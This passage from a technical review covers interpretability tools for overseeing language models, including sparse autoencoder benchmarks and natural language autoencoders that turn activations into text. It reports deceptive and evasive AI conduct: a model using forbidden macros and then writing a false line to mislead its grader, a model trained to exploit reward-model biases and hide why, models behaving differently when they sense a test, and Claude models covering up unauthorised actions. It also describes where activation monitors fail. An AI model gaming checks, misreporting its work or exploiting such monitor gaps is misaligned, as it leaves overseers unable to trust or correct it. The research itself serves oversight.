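Probing also requires someone to know what to look for and to have labelled examples. SAEs did better when the researchers were looking for surprises. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent picked out sentences with the wrong label. In a dataset of human and AI writing, latents showed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, which a probe could use to tell them apart without learning anything about style. Ordinary probes could reveal the same problems, but with more work. An overseer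 who doesn't know what a model might be hiding is in a similar position to those researchers, and an AUC on labelled examples doesn't measure this kind of help.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes to bring a concept into its text. *AxBench* (2025) uses a language model to score the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: fluency, following the user's instruction, and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one gives a zero overall. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better.

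In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give a partial rebuttal. They suspected that the problem lay in how people chose and labelled latents. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of their effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. These latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in *AxBench*, but prompting still worked better.

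The LoRA score is not fully comparable, because it came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. But randomly chosen latents with their usual published labels still steered about as poorly as *AxBench* had reported. The choice of latents and labels therefore made a large difference, and neither choice affects a reconstruction score.

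An SAE's automated interpretability score is only a weak guide to how well it steers a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their interpretability scores with their steering scores. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents but slightly negative among those with about 520.

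Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. Steering scores were 53% higher on average than with the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

An average interpretability score may also hide the latents that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that in some SAEs, the latents that contribute most of the total activation are harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicate each other. In the median SAE, ten latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on a typical input. An average that counts every latent equally gives these ten almost no weight.

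### Good reconstructions of a random model

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested reconstruction scores on models that process medical scans. They trained SAEs on about 910,000 CT and MRI images as represented by two image models: BiomedParse, which specialises in medical images, and DINOv3, which does not. As a control, they also used a version of BiomedParse with random weights, which had learned nothing. They tried 32 SAE settings per model and measured how well they could identify the anatomy in an image from the SAEs' latents.

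| Image model | R² of the SAEs | AUC for anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | about 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | about 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 |

Some SAEs reconstructed the random model better than any SAE reconstructed DINOv3, but the random model's SAE latents were far less useful. DINOv3 also gave the best AUC despite having a lower R² than BiomedParse. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is not enough to judge whether a representation is useful. The task was anatomical classification, and the dataset excludes scans that show disease, so the study doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy.

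The random model's low AUC may not be due to the SAEs. A random network may hold little usable information about anatomy, which would limit even an SAE that reproduced its activations perfectly. The experiment shows that an overseer can't use R² to judge whether a model's activations are worth reading. But an overseer usually has one trained model and has to choose among tools for it, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the SAE with the higher R² is more useful in that case.

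Researchers can at least use task measures to distinguish a trained model from a random one. In a March 2025 update to their online account of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a random version of it. The SAEs from the trained model scored significantly higher on most measures, but not on TPP.

### Reliability and validity

All these results depend on whether the task scores are reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree and the differences it finds are larger than its noise. It is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. For example, a tape measure gives a reliable figure for head size, but that figure is not a valid measure of intelligence.

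*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures of overall quality, using reconstruction scores for comparison. One of the six was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about

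2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and the 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs. For probing on 113 datasets with five latents, the required difference was 0.008. For SCR with 500 deleted latents it was 0.086, about a quarter of the SAE's whole score.

Chanin then trained four clearly different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored them repeatedly during training. In the table below, the signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the SAEs' average scores divided by the fluctuation in scores from one checkpoint to the next. The correlations come from a separate set of 35 SAEs trained on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, where Chanin could measure how closely the latents matched the true features.

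| Measure | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with feature recovery | Score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 14.2 | None given | Improves |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 5.4–6.6 | 0.49 to 0.87 | Improves |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 3.5–3.9 | 0.65 | Falls for 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR, 500 deleted | 1.5 | −0.64 | Falls |
| TPP, 10 deleted | 1.1–1.6 | −0.03 | Improves |
| TPP, 500 deleted | 1.1–1.6 | 0.60 | Falls |

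MSE tied with explained variance as the most stable and discriminating measure. Every SAE's scores on SCR and TPP with 500 deleted latents got worse with training. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for the synthetic data, with the true features as its latents and exactly the right strengths. This dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR, even at the standard setting of 10 deleted latents.

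MSE led partly because two of the four SAEs had 50 active latents and two had 100, and an SAE with more active latents can nearly always reconstruct better. MSE therefore partly reflected a difference that the researcher had chosen. But reconstruction scores also did well in a harder test, in which all the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs with 100 active latents and differed only in the number of nested levels. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished these variants, and four of the seven were reconstruction scores. The measures' rankings of these similar SAEs were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four clearly different SAEs.

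Chanin's summary table rates the validity of reconstruction scores as "high" but gives no correlation for them. Earlier experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on the same synthetic data suggest that this rating is too high when the SAEs differ in design. Of the five designs they tested, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best despite explaining little variance.

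When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Their flexible way of choosing latents apparently let them use accidental overlaps between features to reduce the squared error, even though this made the latents worse.

The ranking of SAE designs is not settled. Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs with random parts did surprisingly well on several tests, also used *SynthSAEBench*, and their Matryoshka SAEs were the worst at both reconstruction and recovery. All 35 of Chanin's trained SAEs had recovery scores of at least 0.56, well above most of the scores Korznikov's team reported, so the two teams must have trained or scored their SAEs differently.

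The audit also weakens part of the SAEBench result, since SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The SCR result may still hold, because SCR still rose with feature recovery when 20 latents were deleted, the setting Karvonen and colleagues focused on, but there is less reason to trust TPP.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, and found probing on 113 datasets to be the most reliable of the six task measures. But an SAE can score well on probing and still have a serious fault. Chanin took a working SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent had the direction of another latent.

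| | Working SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the probing and interpretability scores, because they depend only on when latents are active. But anyone who used the shuffled SAE to edit or steer the model would push the model's activations in the wrong directions. MSE would reveal the fault, because the reconstructions would be badly wrong. A team that replaced MSE with a probing score would have a noisier measure and lose this check.

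## Text explanations trained to reconstruct activations

People have to work out what an SAE latent means before they can use it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this step because its output is in English. But its training rewards text that produces a good reconstruction, whether or not the text is true or even readable. An overseer who relies on an NLA therefore needs separate evidence that explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves.

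### How the two halves work

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take all the activations for an NLA from one layer, which was two-thirds of the way through the model for their three main Claude NLAs.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with one special token marking where the vector goes. A model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers replace the special token's list with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its explanation as it would any other text.

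The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear step converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. If the explanation quoted all the text the target model had processed, the reconstructor could produce almost the same activation just by processing it the same way. The length limit prevents this, but the explanations still sometimes quote source sentences word for word.

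### The warm start

An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, because it has never received one. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, a round of ordinary supervised training. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They pair each answer with the target model's activation at the last token of the passage. The verbalizer learns to write the answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training begins.

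Opus 4.5 saw only the passages, not the activations, so its answers are informed guesses about what the target model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The answers are short paragraphs with bold headings, and this style persists through the rest of training.

The warm start also keeps the text readable. In some early runs without it, the explanations became garbled while FVE went up. A researcher who watched only the score would have thought these runs were going well.

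### Training on the reconstruction score

In each step of the main training, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and the researchers then adjust both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict each activation from its explanation with less squared error.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of separate words and cannot be adjusted smoothly. Its reward is the negative squared error, −‖x − r‖², where x is the activation and r the reconstruction. If both have length one,

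‖x − r‖² = 2(1 − cos(x, r))

so the reward is 0 for a perfect match and −4 for a vector in the opposite direction.

The researchers trained their NLAs for open models with GRPO, a method that compares several explanations of the same activation. Suppose four explanations lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average reward is −0.3, so training makes the first explanation more likely and the last one less likely. The reward applies to the whole explanation, so if the best one contains a false sentence, that sentence also becomes more likely.

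A second term in the objective, a KL penalty, reduces the reward when the verbalizer's word choices drift too far from a reference model's. Together with the warm start, this penalty kept the explanations readable. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount, and it ended at 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

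### Chalnev's independent version

Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a very similar method, developed independently and tested on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It also uses a supervised warm-up, a KL penalty and reinforcement learning that rewards reconstruction. It limits descriptions to 128 tokens, and the reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations.

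This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's FVE. For vectors of length one, FVE is 1 − 2(1 − c) / (1 − m²), where c is the average cosine similarity and m is the length of the mean activation. A cosine similarity of 0.8 gives an FVE of 0.6 if m is 0, but only about 0.38 if m is 0.6.

Chalnev reconstructed 1,000 activations from their descriptions and checked which original each reconstruction was closest to. The closest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time, so the descriptions were specific enough to tell the activations apart. Chalnev then had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, and compared its accuracy with that of a linear probe on the activations.

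| Question about the text | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The result for language was no better than guessing, apparently because the training text was all in English. Adding other languages raised it to 78.5%.

In another test, the model read a multiplication such as "4 * 7 =", and Chalnev looked for the answer in the description. Descriptions could identify one activation among 1,000, but when the answer had two digits, none of the 50 descriptions contained the right number, and about half had the right first digit. A linear probe found the first digit every time, so the activation contained it even when the description did not.

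Chalnev attributes this to the reward, which favours any text that puts the reconstructor in a similar state, as a plausible guess at the source text often does. For a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description said Sarah was giving away marbles. Chalnev also warns that a verbalizer that guesses the source text could solve a problem itself and report a result the activation never contained. This was an interim report on a small model. Anthropic's larger NLAs may do better, but their reward has the same weakness.

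### Tests with known answers

For each of the five tests on which the Claude NLAs improved during training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew something that the activation should contain. One test used cases where the assistant held back in its answer for ethical reasons. The researchers note that a language model given the full source text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but do not show that NLAs are better than other methods.

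The improvement is evidence that FVE is a useful signal within one training run, but anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with FVE. Writing quality, for example, declined during training, so higher FVE went with worse writing.

Across the three models, however, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests, even though its FVE was lower throughout training than those of the NLAs for two smaller models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. The researchers caution that this comparison is hard to interpret because the target models differ and because they chose the training settings and budget separately for each one. Opus 4.6 may represent the relevant facts more clearly, and its verbalizer is a more capable model. Still, anyone using FVE to predict which NLA would be the most informative would usually have been wrong.

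More training on reconstruction also did not reliably make the verbalizer a better starting point for other tools. The researchers took Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four stages of training and fine-tuned each to answer direct questions about activations. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 with no earlier training in reading activations, but the one from the warm start sometimes beat those with more training. A simpler method, in which the model first learns to reproduce the text just before an activation, was often about as good.

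*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test by outside researchers on the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. For word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", the researchers added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to the verbalizer. With activations taken at the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the explanations named the fourth word ("queen" in this example), and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. When the researchers kept only the analogies where the verbalizer never named the fourth word from the third word's activation alone, the figure was still 77% to 82%.

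This partly answers Chalnev's concern. No passage of text had produced the combined vector, so the verbalizer could not have succeeded just by guessing the source. The same paper reports that NLAs could usually recover a secret word from the difference between an original model and a version fine-tuned to conceal that word. They did worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

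### Rewriting and editing explanations

Because the researchers train both halves of an NLA together, the two could learn to encode information in word order or punctuation, where no reader would notice it. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations and measured how much FVE fell. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The information is therefore mostly in the meaning of the text, not its exact form.

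However, the test cannot detect every kind of code. In the first section's example, a verbalizer wrote "king" to mean a treaty. A paraphrase might change "king" to "monarch" and a translation might change it to "roi", but the reconstructor could probably still recover the treaty from either word, so FVE would stay high.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it more coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops because both rewrites remove information. But the second drop suggests the score can reward contradictions. If the verbalizer is unsure which of two things an activation represents, mentioning both may lead the reconstructor to output a vector between the two, which is often the safest guess under squared error. A reader, however, has to work out which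 claim to believe.

The researchers also used edited explanations to change a model's behavior. Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, apparently a plan for the next rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

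This test has a weakness because the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not specify which number to write. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

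### Measuring unspoken test awareness

Nobody can check directly whether a model represents its situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied factors that should make a model more or less likely to do so, and looked at whether the NLA measurements changed as expected. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and had a language model judge whether any indicated awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time.

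They first compared 16 evaluations with real use of Opus 4.6. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The figure was below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The NLA flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

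Next, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from those it has when a prompt tells it that it is being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they pushed towards those activations and fell when they pushed away. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For instance, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

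The first and third comparisons change the model's input text. A verbalizer that merely recognised exam-like text could produce the same pattern, even if the model had inferred nothing about being tested. The second comparison is less open to this objection because the prompts stay the same. But it tests whether the NLA can detect a known signal added to the activations, which is easier than detecting one that arises naturally.

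The measure is also not a probability. A transcript counts as aware if any one of 50 explanations is flagged, so checking more tokens could only raise the figure. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it suspected a test. The model's remark was a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the explanations right next to it did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

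### Auditing a model with a planted motive

The auditing test from the first section comes closest to an overseer's job. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The documents listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting errors in its grader, not just find some of its odd habits.

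The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use various tools. Without access to the target's training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a grader. The NLA explanations sometimes described a habit as a known bias of reward models.

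The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. But the NLA's two halves started as copies of the target, so their weights already contained some knowledge of those documents. When an explanation named the Oxford study, that detail could have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result to mean that training brings out the target's hidden knowledge. An auditor can follow up on such a detail wherever it came from, but it is weak evidence about what the target represented at that moment.

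The result also depended on the layer. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models in general. In a new investigation, researchers would not know the right layer in advance, and a good reconstruction at one layer would not show what another contains.

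NLAs also helped when the auditor could search all of the training data. But when it could search only the pretraining text, it often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. NLAs mainly helped the auditor connect the odd habits to a single cause. They did not significantly increase the number of habits it found in any version of the test. An auditor that had only an NLA and conversations with the target still failed at least 85% of the time.

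### False claims and worse writing

The explanations often contain confabulations, which are fluent claims that the source text does not support and may even contradict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from explanations and check them against the source. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a real set of records that the passage did not mention.

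The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE rose. The researchers take this as a sign that training probably does not directly encourage confabulation, but training does not remove it either. The next section describes an experiment that started from false explanations and a case where confabulation increased with training.

If deleting a claim hardly changes the reconstruction, the claim may be false, but the researchers consider this only a weak check on any one claim. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. But deleting a false claim related to the passage also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. For example, the name of the wrong Korean source may still point the reconstructor towards Korean history and so improve the score. The results for individual explanations were also noisy.

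Claims that appeared in the explanations for several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers give more weight to recurring themes than to single details. But they tested this only on claims about the source text, which they could check against the text itself. They had no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

Some of the decline in writing quality came from a logarithm that the researchers had applied to the reward, originally to limit the influence of unusually large errors. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the explanations were much better written and more coherent at the same FVE. Two NLAs can therefore have the same reconstruction score even when one's explanations are much easier to read.

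A newer method avoids training a reconstructor. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trains a model to write passages that produce a given direction in the target model's activations. Anyone can check a passage by running it through the target model, so the method cannot rely on a private code between an explainer and a reconstructor. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B, these passages matched new activations better than an NLA, but were only about as good at identifying the concepts behind the directions researchers use for steering. The output is also a set of examples, so readers still have to work out what the examples have in common.

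### Use in late 2026

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts for repeated code). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain this, but the NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

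An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript this way. Investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read, and the blackmail test shows that a random sample can miss an important passage.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that concern about models' unwritten reasoning had made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team investigates incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey reports that methods for monitoring activations can catch problems that outputs and written reasoning do not reveal, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Investigators can check a monitor's false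 alarm against the transcript or with another method, but they may have no reason to look for a problem the monitor misses.

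## Explanations that reconstruct well and are false

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs, reconstruction improved, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. This can happen because three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse:

- It identifies the activation, so a decoder can tell this activation from others.
- Its claims are true.
- It lets a reader reject false alternatives.

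Suppose a user asks a chatbot about trademark compliance. The explanation "a question about copyright compliance" is false, but it could still pick the activation out from a thousand unrelated ones. A reader given the true explanation "a legal question" couldn't rule out copyright.

Chalnev's descriptions led back to the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but this tested only identification. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) quotes Chalnev's view that the result mostly confirms "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

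### An NLA trained on false statements

To test how much reconstruction depends on truth, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) changed the warm start. They asked Claude to write something false but related to the important features of each passage, instead of describing those features. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

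They trained two NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, one on these statements and the other on normal descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the NLAs' explanations of activations from 1,000 new passages into claims and scored each claim against its passage, from 0 for false to 1 for true.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's own text, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
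| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although claims from the normal one were about ten times as likely to be true. Reinforcement learning on the reconstruction score made the false-start NLA very slightly more truthful and the normal one much less truthful.

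Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description in the warm start. It disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city after 200 steps. A fixed sentence uses up some of the limited length without giving the reconstructor any information, but false statements about a passage vary with the passage, so a reconstructor can learn from them.

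### How false text can carry an activation

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the score. NLA explanations typically have three paragraphs, and the last one describes the final token the model has read. Claude nearly always quoted this token correctly, even when told to make every statement false. Earlier work had found that deleting the last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA with only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of a high score may therefore come from the final token, which an overseer can already read in the transcript.

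The other explanation is that the claims are false in a consistent way. If Claude invents one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about contracts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the falsehood. This would resemble the code in the first section, where "king" stood for a treaty. Both explanations could be right, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

The style of the text also seems to have little effect on the final reconstruction score. In a quick follow-up run, the warm start trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens instead of describing them. It quoted poorly, and its FVE after the warm start was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new baseline. By the end of training, both had reached 0.67, and the quoting NLA was inventing passages that often had the right subject or tone.

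These experiments used one small and fairly old model, and 20,000 documents instead of the 100,000 that Anthropic used. The percentages come from a single judge and may be harsh. For a passage about exercise machines, the false-start NLA wrongly described a book, but it mentioned exercise programmes and gave the final fragment, "exer", correctly. A reader would learn more from this than one would expect from a figure of 0.7%.

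NLAs for larger models may also make true claims much more often. With Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and other entities, and 24% of claims about details were true. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, so ranking the three NLAs by FVE would have put the most truthful one last.

### More informative but less reliable

Lek and colleagues found that false claims can increase while explanations become more useful. They reran Anthropic's recipe on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. A judge model compared each explanation with its source text and calculated R, the share of assertions that the text did not support or contradicted. In a separate check, it saw only the explanation and counted D, the number of writing defects, such as unclear wording, contradictions and repetition. The researchers combined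 the two into one index:

index = ½ (R/R₀ + D/D₀)

where R₀ and D₀ are the values after the warm start. Over the course of training, the index had a correlation with FVE of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

Both the index and FVE rose during training, so these figures do not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Most of the rise in the index probably comes from the writing. By late in training, the number of defects per explanation had grown by 0.71 to 1.00, to about 1.5, which means it had at least roughly doubled. R had risen by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, an increase of less than a fifth.

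To measure useful information, the researchers paired similar source texts and wrote a question with a different correct answer for each. For example, the answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice if the text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and Bob if it is "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge had to answer from an explanation alone. The researchers measured how much higher the judge's log-probability for the correct answer was with the right explanation than with the explanation of the other text. This difference grew from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps.

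Most of this growth came from the other text's explanation becoming more misleading. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew less, from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. Without an explanation, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 50%, so with the right explanation it typically gave 60–67% at first and 68–82% later.

The rise in unsupported claims differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for Claude. Zhang and Turner's normal NLA, also for a small open model, became less truthful too, so model size may matter. But the two teams and Anthropic used different judges and definitions of a false claim. The problem also remains in a larger model. When Lek and colleagues tested NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76% of assertions were unsupported or contradicted for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. None of the three teams found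 that false claims became clearly rarer as a normally started NLA learned to reconstruct better.

### True information that squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to squared error. Suppose the activation and its reconstruction both have length one, and let μ be the average of all the activations that fit an explanation. The lowest expected squared error that any reconstructor can achieve is then

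2 − 2‖μ‖

The score therefore depends only on the average of the remaining possibilities. In the example from the first section, the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The table gives the lowest possible error for each of four explanations.

| Explanation | Length of μ | Lowest expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| "Left or right" | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | 0.71 | 0.59 |
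| "Right" | 1 | 0 |

"Left or right" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, so they are equally informative. But "right or up" earns a large reward, while "left or right" earns none because the two directions cancel. Real activations will rarely cancel this neatly, but any true statement that leaves widely separated possibilities will earn a smaller reward than its information warrants. Blurred images in the perception-distortion tradeoff have the same cause.

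### What Flow-NLA changes

Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' method, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its explanation helps.

Suppose the true activation is "right", at (1, 0), and the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.50). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction. Without an explanation, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. The best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. If the explanation is "left or right", "up" is impossible and "right" has a probability of over 95%. The best guess moves to (0.91, 0), and the error falls to about 0.01.

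The reward sums the errors over a wide range of noise levels, because a nearly clean copy reveals the answer and a copy that is almost all noise brings back the old problem. Over that range, the reward for "left or right" is about log 2, or one bit, which is the amount of information it contains.

The table compares ordinary NLAs with Flow-NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same models. Classification accuracy measures how well the judge can use the explanation to identify properties of the source text, such as topic or tense.

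| Model | Method | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted assertions | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

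Flow-NLA's explanations were about as informative on this test and contained fewer false claims, though most of their assertions were still unsupported or contradicted. The improvement came mainly from keeping confabulation near its warm-start level, whereas ordinary training increased it. On another test, predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly worse for two of the three models. Lek and colleagues accept that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording, since it measures how well text predicts an activation, not whether the text is true. They also note that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

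### Choosing between a true account and a false one

An overseer often has to decide which of several accounts of a model is right. Denamganaï argues that NLA training does not include this task, because it compares an explanation's reconstruction with one activation without comparing rival accounts of that activation. To test the consequences, Denamganaï took the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and used its reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector, and the test selected the account whose vector was closest to the real activation. This test favours the NLA, because a human reader never sees the activation.

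Denamganaï first compared the explanation of each of 40 conversations with eight explanations of other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, another language model made one claim in the right explanation false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The unedited explanation won 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

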